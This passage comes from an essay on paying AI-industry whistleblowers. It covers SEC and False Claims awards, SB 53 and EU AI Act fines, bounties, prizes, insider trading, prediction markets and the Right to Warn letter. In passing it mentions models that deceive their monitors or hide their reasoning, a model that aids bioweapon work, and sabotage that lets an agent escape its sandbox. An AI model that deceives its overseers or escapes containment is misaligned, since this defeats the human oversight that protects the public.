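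Winning a case does not guarantee an award, however, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, settled with the SEC for a penalty of half that amount. The Legal 500 mentions two investment advisers that settled cases over AI washing, or exaggerating how much a business uses AI. They were penalized $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024, so a whistleblower would have earned nothing from either case.

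Those cases also did not concern safety. The SEC says it is now concentrating on AI disclosures, but the example National Law Review gives is how accurately firms describe their AI investments. An insider with evidence of a false safety claim would have to show that the claim mattered to investors. That should be easier if the company used the claim to win business or if the failure could lead to expensive lawsuits. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers expect a surge of AI-related tips to produce some compelling cases eventually, though no safety case has yet shown how large the sanctions might be.

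False statements to government customers could bring whistleblowers larger rewards. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave several leading developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer had obtained the full sum by lying about safety tests, and a court treated all of it as the government's loss, the company would owe triple that amount, $600 million, and the whistleblower's 15–25% share would be $90–150 million. Courts often find a smaller loss, because the government has usually received something useful. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1, and triple damages on a $1 sale would give an insider little incentive to report even a serious lie.

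Whistleblower reward programmes mostly don't cover breaches of a safety law. California can fine a developer that ignores its own SB 53 framework, but SB 53 does not give the informant a share of the fine. If California's attorney general wins his case, the two OpenAI employees whose ignored e-mails may help him would not automatically receive a share either.

### Danger without a penalty

The San Francisco researcher found that an internal model helped with making a biological weapon, but her company had broken no law. Her discovery is therefore of kind (c), and there is no penalty for her to share. A good lawyer would look for a false statement in the company's papers, and might well find one. But the size of the award would depend on what the company had told investors or customers, and very little on how many people the model could kill. If two companies ran equally dangerous models,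 only the one that had overstated its safety would have to pay. A cautious company might respond by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, but they can still write it in vague terms.

Penalties usually grow with the harm, so a percentage can also be worth far more after a disaster than before it. An insider who reports a dangerous test result in time may prevent the harm that would have led to a large penalty. The SEC discourages waiting by reducing awards for delay, but those reductions don't provide a penalty to share when the harm never happens.

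### The expected award against the expected loss

Even where a law applies, the award may be too small. In the first section's inequality, an insider reports if q·a·F + M > r·L.

Suppose the chance of a penalty (q) is 0.2, the insider's share (a) is 0.3, the chance of retaliation (r) is 0.6 and the resulting loss (L) is $2 million. These values are assumptions. A 20% chance of a penalty may be reasonable for someone with good documents but is far too high for most tipsters. The 30% share is the most the SEC pays. The 60% chance of retaliation is roughly the rate in Beri and Baker's sample of well-known whistleblowers, and the $2 million loss comes from the first section's example.

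An insider with a 60% chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $1.2 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If California did pay an award, a 20% chance of receiving 30% of that penalty would be worth $60,000, a twentieth of the expected loss. The penalty would have to be $20 million for the expected award to equal the expected loss. Even if a $1 million penalty were certain, the insider could expect only $300,000. Under the SEC's rules, a single maximum fine would not qualify for an award, because sanctions must exceed $1 million.

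| Case | Penalty (F) | Expected award (q·a·F) | Value the insider must put on doing right (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | $0 | $0 | More than $1.2 million |
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | $60,000 | More than $1.14 million |
| SB 53, maximum in an earlier draft | $10 million | $600,000 | More than $600,000 |
| Break-even | $20 million | $1.2 million | Anything above zero |
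| EU AI Act, 3% of a $5 billion turnover | $150 million | $9 million | None needed |

The figures are very different in the EU, where the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million. The same assumptions would then give an expected award of $9 million, more than seven times the expected loss, and even a 10% share would give $3 million. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a fine a tenth as large would reduce the $9 million to $900,000. The EU also pays no awards, so a is zero there, whatever the size of the fine.

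Neither jurisdiction therefore combines large penalties with an award for insiders. California would need to add an award and make its penalties much larger, while the EU would only need to add an award.

If an insider values money 10% less for each year of delay and the award takes five years, as Kim's did, the break-even penalty rises from $20 million to about $34 million. Without the delay, halving the chance of retaliation would cut it from $20 million to $10 million. Anonymity might lower it further, since a company cannot easily punish someone it can't identify. If filing through a lawyer reduced r to 0.1, a penalty of about $3.3 million would be enough. But someone on a small research team may be easy to identify, especially if the company knows who ran a particular test.

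### A whistleblower office for AI

Beri and Baker propose an office that would receive reports from the whole AI industry, investigate them and pay a share of the resulting sanctions, as the SEC does. Insiders could report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website. The office would also advise people who were unsure whether they had seen a violation, and could help foreign whistleblowers obtain S visas, which the US gives to some informants. Beri and Baker want the office to have enough staff to sort useful tips from the rest, and they want training at companies so that employees know it exists.

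Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Wu (2025), which is more theoretical. They designed their office to help enforce regulations, so its awards would depend on what those regulations forbid. In a country with few binding rules, the office would receive many reports it could not pay for.

They suggest that such a programme could also help enforce export controls, where the US already has rules and large penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips 10–30% of the fines collected. Export law allows a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal shipment worth $10 million could bring a $20 million fine, the break-even figure above. However, the most likely claimants would work for chip distributors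 and data centres. The bill would not help someone who found that a model was deceiving its monitors.

An approval system would make more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's permission before training a very large model and again before deploying it, much as aircraft makers need a certificate before they sell a new type of plane. It identifies deployment without permission, including use inside the company, as a major enforcement problem, and recommends stronger whistleblower protections by the time the system begins.

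Under such a system, the San Francisco researcher's company would probably need approval to use its model internally. If it hid the weapons problem to get that approval, or used the model without approval, she could report an offence, and legislators could attach a penalty and an award to that offence. This would help with many failures of kind (c), but only by turning them into kind (b), and only if the regulator thought of the danger before the insider found it.

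### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a more radical system for enforcing the law in general. The legislature would set a fine for each offence, and whoever first proved the offence in court would receive all of it. Everyone would have to carry insurance to cover any fines, so a successful bounty hunter could count on being paid. Courts would still decide guilt, but private individuals would detect and prosecute most offences.

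For an AI developer, this could mean a $50 million fine for concealing a serious incident, with an insurance policy to cover the fine. An engineer with the logs could bring the case herself, or work with a specialist firm and split the bounty, without having to persuade an overworked agency to take an interest. Because the successful claimant's share rises from 30% to 100%, the break-even penalty in the earlier calculation falls from $20 million to $6 million if she keeps the whole bounty. It might fall further if specialists won more often than agencies do.

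Before anything goes wrong, the insurer would charge a careless developer more, and could require better monitoring or the right to inspect the developer's tests as a condition of cover. Insurers might end up supervising developers in more detail than a government could, and would have their own money at stake.

An insurer's interests change once a failure has happened. It must pay if someone proves the offence, so it may be as keen as the developer to keep the evidence hidden. It would also struggle to cover a catastrophe that brought many claims at once. Bounty hunters who keep the whole fine have a strong reason to provoke offences, exaggerate them or pay employees to copy confidential files. Courts could throw out bad cases and punish fabrication, but an innocent company would still have to spend money defending itself and reveal some of its secrets.

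Hanson's fine-insured bounties change who enforces a rule and who gets the money, but they too need a legislature to decide what the rule forbids.

### Fixed prizes

A prize that doesn't depend on a penalty avoids this difficulty. A government or charitable foundation could promise, say, $5 million for evidence that a developer was hiding a dangerous capability, whether or not the developer had broken the law. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already does something similar for information about terrorism and some cyberattacks. It pays up to a fixed maximum, based on the value of the information, and does not need to collect a fine first.

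In the inequality, the prize replaces a·F, and q becomes the chance that the judges accept the evidence. To balance the expected loss of $1.2 million, the prize must be $6 million if that chance is 0.2, but only $2.4 million if clear rules and competent judges raise the chance to 0.5. Penalties tend to grow with the harm, and the payer could correct for this by paying more for early reports than for late ones.

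The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous without a legal finding to rely on. To win a $5 million prize, a tester might present an ordinary jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) as a hidden catastrophe, or keep quiet about a problem that colleagues could have fixed quickly. The judges would need technical staff and access to the model, which the company could refuse. A private foundation could not compel the company to cooperate, and might be sued for encouraging employees to break their contracts. A public body could handle both problems better, but Congress would have to give it the power to demand access, the money for the prizes and a definition of danger that courts would accept.

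## The case for letting insiders profit from trading

A prize for evidence of danger needs judges who can tell a hidden catastrophic risk from an ordinary jailbreak. Supporters of insider trading would leave that judgment to investors. If an engineer could bet against her company's shares and then expose a safety failure, she would profit within days when the price fell, even if the company had broken no law. No official would have to approve the payment.

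Henry Manne, an American law professor, made the general argument in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. Suppose investors pay $100 for a share that an insider knows is worth $80. Her selling pushes the price down a little, so people who buy afterwards overpay by less. Manne thought the people who trade with her lose little, since most of them had already decided to buy. He also saw trading profits as a good way to pay employees for valuable information.

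Macey (2007), in *Getting the Word Out about Fraud*, applied the case for insider trading to whistleblowing. He argues that an insider who trades on knowledge of a fraud does much the same thing as one who reports it, so it is odd that the law prosecutes traders and protects whistleblowers. He thinks trading is often more effective, because a trader who is right about the fraud doesn't have to persuade anyone to act, as a whistleblower does. Macey would encourage both but keep the ban on blackmail, in which the insider is paid to keep the fraud hidden.

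Ribstein (2011), in *The whistleblower rules and insider trading*, wanted whistleblowers' trades to replace much of the SEC's award system. The size of the price movement would indicate how important the information was and determine how much the insider earned. Lambert, a law professor at the University of Missouri, would legalise only insider trades that push a price down. He argues that overvalued shares do more damage than undervalued ones, and that markets have fewer other ways of correcting them.

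These writers were mainly concerned with fraud and mispriced shares. The victims of fraud are often shareholders, so a more accurate price helps them directly. But the people a dangerous model might hurt may own no shares, and a lower price helps them only if the trade also exposes the failure.

Trading adds a term to the first section's inequality. If T is the profit the insider expects from the trade, she reports if

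q·a·F + T + M > r·L

T can be positive even when there is no penalty and F is zero.

### Short sales, puts and the shares an insider could use

A short seller who sells a borrowed share for $100 and buys it back at $90 keeps $10, less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $130 instead, she loses $30, and her possible loss has no upper limit.

A put option expires on a set date. A put that gives the right to sell a share at $100 is worth $10 on its last day if the share has fallen to $90, and nothing if the share is above $100. The buyer can lose only what she paid for the option.

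Until recently, neither trade was possible in the shares of the best-known independent AI developers. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (WBUR, *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq*, 2026). Options followed four days later, and about 160,000 contracts traded in the first hour (CNA, *Anthropic options debut with brisk volume*). OpenAI is still private. Altman said in September that its listing had slipped to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). EconoTimes still expected it to list in the first half of that year (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

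Shorting a private company is difficult because the company controls who may own its shares. In May, when Anthropic was private, it warned that any transfer of its shares without board approval was void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026).

Short sellers may be unable to find shares to borrow even after a company lists. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains* reports that the investor Dan Niles tried to short Anthropic just after its debut and found no shares available. Only about 6% of the company's shares were free to trade then, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Some traders evidently found shares later, because Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* describes a rise in the number sold short.

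Cryptocurrency traders didn't have to borrow shares to bet against Anthropic. A contract on the Hyperliquid platform tracked the price of one Anthropic share before and after the listing, and its largest open position was a $30 million bet that the price would fall, according to UA.News' *Crypto traders value Anthropic 5% below first Nasdaq close*.

### The size of the bet

Suppose an insider owns $2 million of her company's shares and expects the price to fall 10% when she exposes a failure. The fall would cost her $200,000. A $2 million short position would only offset that loss, so she would have to short more than $2 million to profit.

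Borrowing fees raise that threshold. If the lender charges 20% a year, which is plausible for hard-to-borrow shares, and she holds the position for three months, the fee is 5% of its value. Half of her gain from the 10% fall then goes to the lender, so she has to short $4 million to break even. The table shows how a $4 million position would turn out.

| What happens | Her own shares | Short position | Fee | Net result |
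|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls 20% | −$400,000 | +$800,000 | −$200,000 | +$200,000 |
| Price falls 10% | −$200,000 | +$400,000 | −$200,000 | $0 |
| Nobody believes her and the price stays put | $0 | $0 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| The disclosure fails and the price rises 10% | +$200,000 | −$400,000 | −$200,000 | −$400,000 |

None of this compensates the insider for retaliation, which the previous section put at an expected loss of $1.2 million. To cover that loss as well, with the same fee and a 10% fall in the share price, she would have to short $28 million of stock. A US broker would normally require half of that, $14 million, as a deposit, and very few engineers have that much. The insiders who could place such a bet are mostly founders and executives, who already have the power to stop a dangerous release.

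She could avoid the loss on her own shares by selling them first. But most existing Anthropic shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, except that non-founder employees could sell 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Puts need less money up front, but they are expensive when a share is volatile. Khaleej Times' *Options on Anthropic shares start trading in brisk volume* (2026) reports that the price of Anthropic's options in November implied moves of about 6% a day. By a standard approximation, a one-month put with a strike price equal to the current share price would cost about 11% of that price (0.4 × 6% × the square root of 21 trading days). If a leaker held the put until it expired, a 10% fall in the share price would not quite cover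 its cost. She could sell it at a profit if the share price fell soon after she bought it, so the trade depends on her knowing when the news will come out, which she does if she publishes it herself.

Her employer would probably object to all of these trades. Many listed companies forbid staff to short their shares or buy puts on them, and federal law bars directors and senior officers from shorting them. Anthropic also considered making all employees sell shares through schedules fixed in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*. If an insider broke such a rule before reporting a danger, she would give the company a reason to fire her unrelated to her report. In a retaliation case, the company could then show, even by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

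### Why US law forbids the trade

SEC Rule 10b-5 bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities. It doesn't mention insider trading, so courts have had to decide when trading on a secret is deceptive. Their answer depends on whether the trader owes someone a duty.

Employees owe a duty to their company's shareholders, so an engineer who knows of a material failure must either disclose it to the public or not trade the company's shares. She may trade once the market has absorbed the news, but by then the profit has gone. Consultants who receive a company's secrets in confidence usually have the same duty, so an outside tester could not freely trade the shares of a developer whose model she had tested.

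The Supreme Court extended the ban to other companies' shares in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their information for himself. Lawyers call this the misappropriation theory.

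Insiders have almost no way around these rules, because a trade pays well only when the information is important enough to make the trade illegal. A failure that would cut the share price by 10%, for example, is material because a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The SEC can seek a penalty of three times the profit, and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Under *O'Hagan*, a person who tells the owner of information that she plans to trade on it has not deceived the owner, so a company's consent can matter. Macey (2023) describes how a company might let insiders pass information to market analysts in return for coverage that makes its shares easier to trade. But a company has no similar reason to let staff profit from its hidden safety failures, so supporters of such trading would need Congress to permit it against employers' wishes.

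### *Dirks v. SEC* and the difference between leaking and selling

Insiders have more freedom to tell other people what they know because of a case that began with a fraud at Equity Funding of America, an insurance and investment company. In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the company, contacted Raymond Dirks, who analysed insurance shares for a New York broker. Secrist told him that the company had vastly overstated its assets and that regulators had failed to act on similar allegations from employees. The SEC had in fact received such allegations as early as 1971. Secrist urged Dirks to check the story and make it public.

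Dirks flew to Los Angeles and interviewed the company's staff. Senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees confirmed it. He asked a *Wall Street Journal* bureau chief to write about it, but the bureau chief declined because he feared a libel suit and didn't believe so large a fraud could have gone undetected. Dirks and his firm did not own or trade the shares, but he spoke openly about the allegations to clients and other investors. Among them were five investment advisers, who sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities.

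Within about two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. California's insurance regulators then seized the company's records and found the evidence. The *Journal* published its story only after that, basing it largely on what Dirks had gathered.

The SEC decided that Dirks had broken the law by passing the allegations to people who sold, but it only censured him, because he had helped expose the fraud. The Supreme Court overturned the censure in 1983, six to three. It held that a person who receives a tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by giving it, and that the insider breaches that duty only if he benefits personally. The benefit can be money, a better reputation that will bring in money later, or the satisfaction of making a gift to a relative or friend who trades. Secrist had received nothing and wanted to expose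 the fraud, so neither he nor Dirks had violated Rule 10b-5.

The three dissenting justices replied, correctly, that the investors who bought shares from Dirks's clients lost the same money whatever Secrist's motives were. But a rule that ignored motive would have punished the disclosure that ended the fraud after official channels had failed to stop it.

The table applies the test to an engineer with damaging test results from a listed AI company.

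| What she does with the results | Insider trading? |
|---|---|
| Gives them to a newspaper and gets nothing in return | No, even if readers sell their shares |
| Gives them to a short seller, for nothing, to expose the failure | Probably not, as in *Dirks* |
| Gives them to her brother so that he can short the shares | Yes, since a gift to a relative who trades is a benefit |
| Sells them to a hedge fund | Yes, and the fund is liable too if it knows the source |
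| Shorts the shares herself before she publishes | Yes |

*Dirks* therefore protects a leak but not Macey's paid version of it. The second row is the least secure, because investigators would look for a hidden favour, and some prosecutors have argued that a separate fraud statute doesn't require any personal benefit. The decision also doesn't protect the leaker from being fired or sued for breach of confidence.

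### Shorting a partner or supplier

Since OpenAI's own shares don't trade publicly, one of its employees might short a listed company that depends on it. *SEC v. Panuwat* tests whether that is legal. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his company. Akin Gump's *The SEC Wins ‘Shadow Insider Trading’ Trial* recounts that seven minutes later he bought securities in Incyte, another mid-sized drug company. Incyte's shares rose when the deal became public, because investors thought Incyte might be the next target.

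In 2024 a jury found Panuwat liable. The judge imposed the maximum penalty of $321,197.40, three times his profit of about $107,000, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024). The trial court reasoned that news about Medivation was material to Incyte because both companies were in the same niche market. It also found that Panuwat had breached a duty to Medivation, whose trading policy covered the securities of "another publicly traded company".

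Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Novel ‘Shadow Trading’ Case Lacked Key Piece, Exec Says* (2025) reports that Panuwat argued on appeal that he had deceived nobody because the policy permitted his trades. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 11 June 2026. One judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while another doubted several of Panuwat's arguments, according to Mondaq's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism From Ninth Circuit In SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory if it upholds the verdict.

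If a ruling for Panuwat rested on the wording of Medivation's policy, it would do little to help an OpenAI employee. OpenAI says its own policies forbid staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report. That would cover a trade in any company's shares. A broader ruling that a worker's duty never extends to another company's shares could help the employee, but it would be hard to reconcile with *O'Hagan*.

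She would also have to find the right company. A safety failure at OpenAI might barely move the shares of Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, because Microsoft has many other businesses. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is much smaller and depends more on a few AI customers. Its shares can evidently be borrowed, since short sellers had sold about a quarter of those free to trade by mid-November, according to AskTraders' *Most Shorted US Stocks*. But the closer the link between the two companies, the easier it is for the SEC to show that news about one was material to the other.

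### Short sellers outside the company

People with no duty to a company can legally do much of what Manne and Macey want. Activist short sellers research a company, take a short position, publish their findings and profit if the price falls. This is legal if they rely on public information or their own investigation and don't lie about what they found.

A case from 2016 is probably the closest precedent for AI safety. A small security firm, MedSec, found weaknesses in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers that could let an attacker interfere with them. MedSec took its findings to the short-selling firm Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer, in return for a share of the trading profits. Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude's shares and published the findings, and the shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation, and some university researchers questioned part of the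 evidence. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed weaknesses in the devices and later approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers.

The trade paid for research that no customer had ordered, and regulators and the company eventually fixed the problem. But patients and potential attackers learned of the danger months before there was a fix. Muddy Waters left out the technical details, which reduced the risk of an attack. Someone shorting an AI company who revealed that its public model could be made to give weapons instructions would have to be at least as careful.

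The SEC's rules also let outsiders earn awards for independent analysis of public information. Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, reportedly received about $14 million for helping with a case against Focus Media, a Chinese advertising company. A short seller can in principle earn both a trading profit and an award.

Outsiders can test the models an AI company has released and compare its promises with its conduct, but they cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. The failures that most need insiders to expose them are therefore also the hardest for short sellers to find. Short sellers could legally trade on an insider's leak under *Dirks*, but if they paid for it, both they and the insider would be breaking the law.

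### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet directly on an event. A contract might pay $1 if OpenAI discloses a serious security incident by the end of the year and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 10 cents, traders think the chance is about 10%, and someone who buys 10,000 contracts for $1,000 makes $9,000 if the event happens. This contract would suit a safety insider better than a short position, because it works for private companies and for failures that investors would ignore.

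Some AI insiders have evidently traded on what they know. OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, Slashdot reports. OpenAI has not named the person or described the bets, so outsiders don't know whether they concerned safety. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions around OpenAI-related events since March 2023 as suspected insider trades, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The firm relied on signs such as account age and bet size, which a lucky outsider could also show.

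Prediction-market companies have courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a useful signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Some also report these traders, as Kalshi did when it flagged about $4,000 of trades with "near-perfect" success by a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast, whose company then fired him (Pollard 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*).

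The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, has a rule modelled on Rule 10b-5 that forbids trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty. An employee who bets on her employer's secrets therefore risks prosecution as well as dismissal. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC also issued a final rule on the data that exchanges and brokers must report about some event contracts, with guidance on information that identifies traders, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). The first parts take effect 60 days after official publication and should make suspicious bets on regulated exchanges easier to trace.

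In late November, the White House was reviewing a broader rule on which contracts exchanges may offer (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*). On 3 December, the CFTC proposed further limits on marketing and incentive programmes (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*).

Even if the law allowed such bets, the market might be too small to make up for a lost career. To make $1.2 million from contracts priced at 10 cents, an insider would need about 1.3 million of them, and the price would probably rise long before she had bought them all.

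People can also bet on an exposé before it is published. In February 2026 a pseudonymous researcher announced that he would soon name a company whose employees had traded on inside information, and Polymarket let people bet on which company it would be. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Insider-Trading Bet May Have Attracted More Insiders* (2026) reports that some people placed suspiciously well-timed bets. They made money from the coming disclosure without contributing anything to it.

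### Objections to legalising the trade

An insider who plans to trade has to keep quiet until her position is in place, while the dangerous model keeps running. Supporters can reply that she could build the position very quickly. A put contract normally covers 100 shares, so the 160,000 Anthropic option contracts traded in the first hour covered about $1.4 billion of shares. A $28 million position would have been 2% of that. She might still wait for other reasons, such as a product launch that would raise the price and leave it further to fall.

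The same figures undermine Manne's claim that the trade itself spreads the truth. A $28 million bet is about 0.0025% of Anthropic's value, based on its outstanding shares at the offer price, and is too small for anyone to notice. The public would learn of the danger only when the insider published it. For AI safety, then, the case for allowing the trade is almost entirely that it rewards disclosure. Congress could deal with the delay by permitting the trade only after she had told a regulator, though the regulator would then need someone able to act on the report.

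Sabotage is more worrying in AI than in accounting. A tester who has shorted the company's stock profits if an agent escapes, and might be able to cause an escape by loosening one sandbox setting. Staff at OpenAI often changed its sandboxes without testing the changes, according to Reuters' sources, so sabotage could look like an ordinary mistake. Congress could deny the profit to anyone who caused the failure, but investigators would have to recover the money from a trader who had already collected it. By contrast, SEC staff examine a whistleblower's conduct before they pay an award.

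Traders can also exaggerate. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. The share prices typically fell and then recovered sharply, which suggests that many of the claims were misleading. Unusual options trading suggested that some authors had bet on the fall. Authors who lost credibility could start again under a new name.

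Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou found a better record for short sellers in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), which looked at companies that had misrepresented their finances. Short selling began to rise about 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more when the misconduct was worse. The misconduct also tended to be discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. These findings are compatible with Mitts's, because Karpoff and Lou started from cases that regulators had already confirmed, while Mitts chose attacks by writers who hid their identity. An anonymous AI insider would look more like the writers Mitts studied. The insider's claims would also be harder to check than claims about a company's finances, because accounts eventually have to match the company's cash, but outsiders may never see the logs of an internal test.

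An investor who buys from an insider pays a price that the insider knows is too high. Manne replied that this investor would have bought from somebody anyway. Uneasy Money's *Henry Manne and the Dubious Case for Insider Trading* (2018), a critique by an economics blog, objects that Manne counts a loss as direct harm only if it comes from theft or fraud, which assumes what he needs to prove. A transfer from investors to a whistleblower might still be worthwhile if it gave the public an early warning, but taking the money from whoever happened to buy the whistleblower's shares would be a strange way to fund one.

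The hardest problem for AI safety is that the insider's reward depends on the company's lost profits. Suppose the San Francisco researcher's company were listed and she owned $2 million of its shares. If she exposed the biological-weapon problem, the price might fall only 1%, because investors might assume that engineers would add a filter. She would then have to short $122 million of shares to cover her expected loss of $1.2 million, even if borrowing them were free. With the 5% borrowing fee, she would lose money however much she shorted. Some investors might even buy, seeing the finding as proof that the model was more capable than its rivals.

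Supporters can answer that serious dangers eventually lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, which investors care about. That is most likely when the company would bear the cost of the harm. If most of the harm would fall on people who could never sue, or would come after investors had sold, the share price could stay almost unchanged and the insider would earn little or nothing for revealing the danger.

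## The case for treating leaks as a public good

Investors won't pay for a warning about harm that the company will never have to pay for, even though the people who might suffer that harm would gain a great deal from the warning. So supporters of treating leaks as a public good think that if everyone benefits when an insider exposes a danger, others should help bear the insider's costs.

### Why insiders leak too little

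An insider's evidence that a model deceives its monitors becomes a public good once a newspaper publishes it, because a hospital and a bank can both act on it and nobody can stop readers from passing it on.

The insider bears the cost alone. Suppose a disclosure costs its source $2 million in lost equity and saves one life among a million people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million (US agencies use somewhat higher figures), the disclosure is worth an average of $10 to each person, and together they gain five times what the source loses. But the source's own share of the benefit is only $10. No single reader would pay $2 million for the disclosure, and although $2 from each would cover the loss, each does better by keeping the $2 and reading the news anyway.

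The source also can't easily sell the information before leaking it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge a secret until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

A leak to a newspaper earns no award, so under the first section's inequality, the insider speaks only if M > r·L. The $10 million benefit to the public affects her decision only to the extent that she cares about strangers. If she is certain to lose the $2 million and values doing right at $500,000, she stays silent, even though speaking would have done $8 million more good than harm.

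A leak may not become more likely when more employees know about a failure. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's sacrifice is enough to benefit a whole group. Suppose ten employees each value the exposure of a failure at $1 million, whoever exposes it, and each would lose $500,000 by leaking it. Any of them would leak if she knew the others would stay silent, but each would rather a colleague did it. If they all follow the same strategy and none can do better by changing hers alone, each must be indifferent between leaking and staying silent. That requires a 50% chance that the other nine all stay silent. Each then leaks with a probability of about 7%, and the chance that nobody leaks is 46%, compared with 25% for two employees and zero for one.

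Diekmann's model leaves out some advantages of larger groups. A company will find it harder to identify a leaker among a hundred suspects than among two, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually strong conscience.

### When publication does harm

Information can be a public good in the economic sense and still be harmful. Once a recipe for a nerve agent is published, it is hard to keep anyone from using it, and one person's use leaves no less for others, just as with a warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk that true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, an information hazard. Anyone who defends leaks therefore has to say which information insiders should publish.

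The table shows what the San Francisco researcher could reveal about her company's internal model.

| What she publishes | Who could use it well | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact: the model helps with biological weapons, and managers have known for weeks | Legislators, customers and other staff, who can demand answers | Attackers and rivals, who learn that such help is possible |
| The evidence: dated test results and messages to managers, without the prompts or answers | Experts and reporters, who can check her claim | The company, which might identify her from the files |
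| The technical detail: her exact prompts and the model's answers | Other developers, who can test their own models | Anyone who wants to repeat the result on another model |

Suppose the fact and the evidence together are worth the $10 million above. Publishing the exact prompts too would add $1 million by helping other developers, but would raise the chance of a $10 billion attack by one in a thousand, an expected harm of $10 million. After subtracting the source's own loss of $2 million, the leak produces a net gain of $8 million without the prompts and a net loss of $1 million with them.

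Leaving out the detail makes a leak harder to check, though. Mills's sources said unreleased models had hidden their reasoning, but readers got no measurements to check this against. An independent expert could examine the full results in confidence and vouch for the claim. The public would then have to trust the expert, and US law would not protect the insider for showing the results to anyone outside the company and the government.

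The technical detail is also the part that companies will pay for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws in OpenAI's software. OpenAI values these reports because attackers don't yet have them. News that a company ignored a danger has no comparable buyer, except perhaps the company itself, which would be paying to keep it quiet.

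### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published by AI company insiders on 4 June 2024, applies some of this reasoning. The signatories wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments about their systems' risks, and none to tell civil society. They argued that while governments lacked effective oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public.

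Of the 13 signatories, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

It asks companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
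2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They will let staff raise concerns with the same recipients and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

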